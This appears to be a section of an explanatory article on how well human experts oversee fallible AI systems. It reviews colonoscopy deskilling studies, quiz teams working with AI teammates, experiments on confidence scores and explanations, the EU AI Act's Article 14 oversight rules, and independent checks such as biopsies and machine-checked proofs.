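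Four Polish centres introduced AI for colonoscopies at the end of 2021, as part of a trial that switched it on for some days and off for others. Budzyń and colleagues later compared colonoscopies done without AI in the period of about three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the change. The 19 endoscopists averaged 27.6 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

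They found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the change and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. The researchers told The Hospitalist that they had expected experienced clinicians to be less affected.

They suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and focused when they work without it. In an earlier experiment, endoscopists moved their eyes less when they had AI. If they had learned to wait for the AI's marker, they might search less thoroughly without it, even though they could still recognise an adenoma as well as ever. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, doubts that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose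 a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead.

Osmani points out that a heavier workload, rather than AI, could also have caused the fall in detection. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, counting those with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first.

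The later patients may also have had fewer adenomas. Endoscopists using AI in the second period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the original 28.4%. This would be expected if the later patients had fewer adenomas and AI helped a little. Budzyń and colleagues instead think that unaided detection had deteriorated, and that trials comparing doctors with and without AI may therefore exaggerate its benefits. But their analysis could easily have missed a difference between the two groups of patients, because it adjusted for age only by separating patients under 60 from older ones, and they did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for a colonoscopy.

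Detection also fell most, by 12.1 points, at the centre where it had been highest (39.7%). The researchers acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, where a more ordinary period tends to follow an unusually good one. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, argued that doctors may have moved their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole lining of the bowel. They consider this safe only if hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when AI is missing or wrong. They recommend regular practice without AI and separate records of performance with and without it. In a published reply, Budzyń and two colleagues wrote that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to provide definitive conclusions.

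### What happened when the AI was removed

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists in Norway before, during and after their use of AI. Across 5,013 colonoscopies, the researchers counted how often the endoscopists found a polyp (a growth on the bowel lining) of at least 5 millimetres.

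| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced (100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced group improved significantly while using AI, in the statistical sense. For the experienced group, the odds of finding a polyp after using AI were 0.93 times the odds before (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). A lasting loss as large as the one in Poland, where the corresponding figure was 0.69, seems unlikely in this group, although the two studies measured different things.

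The studies are compatible because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. They also point out that doctors' skills can change for other reasons. The inexperienced endoscopists had months of extra practice by the last phase, which could have hidden a loss. Bainbridge's warning about unused skills may apply to colonoscopy, but these studies do not establish this.

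It is also unclear why the AI made no difference to the experienced doctors. They may already have been finding the polyps it marked, or they may have ignored it. Pedersen and colleagues mention that some endoscopists found its sound signal disturbing. Someone who ignores an AI avoids its bad advice but also misses its good advice, so a test of whether experts can tell the two apart has to measure how often they follow bad advice and how often they reject good advice.

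### Quiz experts with fallible teammates

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) measured both in a quiz tournament. Twenty-three experienced players formed nine teams, which chose AI teammates from a pool of 16. In one part of the game, the AI could answer by itself unless the team muted it. In the other, the team gave an answer, saw answers from two AIs with confidence scores and explanations, and then made a final choice.

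The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and an AI picked at random was right 59.4% of the time. After seeing the AIs' answers, the teams were right 81.7% of the time. They gave up a correct answer for a wrong AI answer in only 1.7% of the cases where this could have happened, and failed to adopt a correct AI answer in 3.9% of the cases where they needed one.

These error rates are low, but they rose sharply when agreement favored a wrong answer. If one AI agreed with the team's wrong answer, the team failed to switch to the other AI's correct answer 64.5% of the time. If both AIs gave the same wrong answer, teams that had the correct answer abandoned it more than 10% of the time. Agreement is usually good evidence, but two AIs that use the same model may share a weakness, just as two temperature displays connected to one probe may show the same error.

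Skill at answering questions did not predict skill at using AI. Teams of middling ability struck the best balance, while one strong team relied on AI too little and one weak team relied on it too much. Gor and colleagues think that expertise made the strong teams overconfident in their first answers. With only nine teams, this is weak evidence about experts in general. But it suggests, in contrast to the mammography result, that the confidence that protects an expert from bad advice can also make her reject good advice.

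The players did learn about their AI teammates. When the two AIs disagreed, teams picked the right one 27% of the time at first and 75% of the time by the end. They also muted AIs more often on topics where the AIs did worse, such as music and spatial reasoning. Eight of the nine teams gained points by muting, although they rarely did so at the best moment. Much like someone who knows about the old scanner, the players could predict something about where an AI would fail without knowing how it worked.

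The quiz players had unusually good conditions for learning this. They committed to an answer before seeing the AIs' answers, and they soon found out who had been right. A radiologist may wait months to learn whether a patient had cancer, and may never find out. The quiz AIs also made many mistakes, partly because the organisers had chosen questions that were hard for them. People using an AI that is wrong once in 200 cases have far fewer mistakes to learn from.

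### When the AI corrects the expert

*Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) reversed the usual roles by having an AI check a human expert. 157 people played students choosing courses with a human adviser. In some versions, the adviser overlooked an invalid choice, then found the mistake by checking a rule book or asking an AI to check, or the AI flagged it automatically. Every student ended up with a valid schedule.

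The mistakes lowered people's trust in the adviser and their willingness to use the adviser again, but the AI's corrections did not increase their trust in the AI. Whether the adviser had asked for the check made no significant difference. Because the AI was always right, the experiment could not test whether experts notice an AI's errors. The results suggest that clients still judge the human expert even when AI does part of the work.

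Allan Tucker, a professor of AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, points out that a clinician who overrules an AI and turns out to be wrong will have to defend that decision, so agreeing may seem less risky. She might then follow a recommendation that she correctly suspects is wrong. More medical knowledge would not solve this problem, because she already knows enough to doubt the recommendation.

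### Explanations, confidence scores and stated limits

Designers display an AI's confidence, explain its answers or describe its weaknesses to help people judge the AI. In Behzad, Gurney and colleagues' *Beyond Predictions* (2025), 272 people judged whether 40 individuals earned more than $80,000 a year. Most of the 272 had help from an AI that judged 32 of the 40 correctly.

People without AI were right 78.0% of the time. Seeing the AI's predictions raised this only to 79.0%, and also knowing that the AI was 80% accurate raised it to 79.6%. Seeing either a confidence score for each prediction (82.5%) or the AI's accuracy for similar individuals (81.5%) made people significantly more accurate than those without AI. These case-specific figures help people decide which predictions to reject, which an average accuracy doesn't do.

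The experimenters paired half of the AI's mistakes with a suitably low figure and half with a misleadingly high one. People who saw either figure were less likely than those who saw only the predictions to follow the mistakes with low figures, and more likely to follow those with high figures. They were using the figure like a gauge and had no way to tell when it was wrong. They also did not report understanding the AI any better than the other groups did.

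Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, studied explanations of an AI that judged whether skin lesions were cancerous. The 418 participants, who were not medical experts, each saw 15 predictions, with a reliability score and a map of the parts of the image that most influenced each prediction. One group also learned that small changes to the image, such as blurring or rotating it, could greatly change the AI's prediction. This warning had a limited and inconsistent effect on how well people's trust matched the AI's accuracy, and that match did not improve over the 15 cases.

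The lack of improvement is not surprising, because participants did not find out which predictions were correct. They also had no obvious use for the warning that blur can mislead the AI, since it helps only people who can recognise when an image is blurred enough to matter. Dermatologists might be able to do this, so the result may not apply to them.

Giving an AI feedback about its mistakes can also distort people's view of its accuracy. In an experiment by Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, 2026), people who corrected the boxes an AI had drawn around objects thought it less accurate than people who only marked its answers right or wrong. All the groups thought the AI was getting worse, although its accuracy stayed the same. When the task was to classify texts, people thought the AI was getting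 better, although it was not. A clinician who often corrects an AI may therefore know its typical errors well but misjudge how often they occur.

The quiz players also tended to trust explanations that contained quotations or repeated words from the question. An explanation's coherence and how well it reflected the question's meaning were better signs that the answer was right. Explanations that cited specific clues did help teams abandon wrong answers. A clinician could similarly use an explanation that pointed to something she could examine, such as a particular shadow on the scan. She could then check the image, which she knows how to read, without having to judge the AI's reasoning.

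### What Article 14 asks of human overseers

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, which include many medical devices. Article 14 of the Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

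- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it

These requirements do not yet apply. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates. The rules for systems used in areas such as employment, education and credit assessment will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for AI in products that already come under EU safety law, such as medical devices, will apply from 2 August 2028.

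Many systems may stay outside the rules for longer. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, though separate provisions cover systems intended for public authorities. A private clinic could therefore keep using mammography software from 2027 without Article 14 ever applying to it. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) adds that the amendment keeps a separate duty on organisations that use high-risk systems, which must ensure that the people overseeing them are competent.

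The evidence supports some of Article 14's requirements better than others. Knowing an AI's limitations helps if people can tell which cases they affect, as the quiz players could with certain topics. A general statement of accuracy or a list of weaknesses might meet the legal requirement but would probably do little to help a radiologist. The chest X-ray research gives reason to doubt that awareness of automation bias protects people from it. The power to override an AI helps only if the person using it notices that something is wrong.

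Competence is also hard to establish. The very experienced radiologists were surely competent to read mammograms, but they misjudged most of them when the suggestion was wrong. A hospital could test its overseers more directly by occasionally giving them cases with known answers, some with correct AI advice and some with wrong advice. Those who accept the correct advice and reject the wrong advice can oversee the AI in cases of that kind, even if they can't explain how it works.

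### Checks that do not require understanding the AI

A biopsy can settle some disagreements between a radiologist and an AI. A doctor removes a little tissue from the spot the AI flagged, and a pathologist examines it under a microscope. Neither has to know why the AI flagged the spot. The result depends on the tissue, so it can show that the AI was wrong even if everyone involved trusted it.

But the check has to be independent. If the pathologist knows that the AI was 98% confident, or uses an assistant with similar weaknesses, the second opinion may repeat the first mistake. Reading a scan before seeing the AI's answer also protects independence. Ventura and colleagues cite research in which people over-relied on AI less often when they had to commit to their own judgment first. The quiz also required this, which may partly explain why the teams so rarely gave up correct answers. When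 an AI identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face, Article 14 normally requires at least two competent people to verify the match separately before anyone acts on it.

A machine-checked proof needs even less trust in the AI that produced it. Someone writes a mathematical claim in a formal language, and a small, well-tested program checks that every step of the proof follows from the rules of logic. The AI may have found the proof in a way nobody understands, but a wrong step will still fail the check.

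People still have to check that the formal claim matches what they mean. Suppose an AI proves that the software in a drug pump never exceeds the maximum dose, but the formal claim covers only the limits for adults. The proof can be correct while the pump gives a child too much. To notice this, someone has to understand drugs and patients, but not the AI.

Few checks in medicine are as complete as this. Biopsies are invasive, so doctors perform them only when something looks suspicious. They can reveal the AI's false alarms, but not cancers that both the AI and the radiologist missed. A hospital could look for missed cancers by having a second radiologist reread a random sample of scans that seemed normal, without seeing the AI's output. If 50 of 10,000 such scans contained a missed cancer, a sample of 500 would include only two or three on average, and the second radiologist might miss those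 too.
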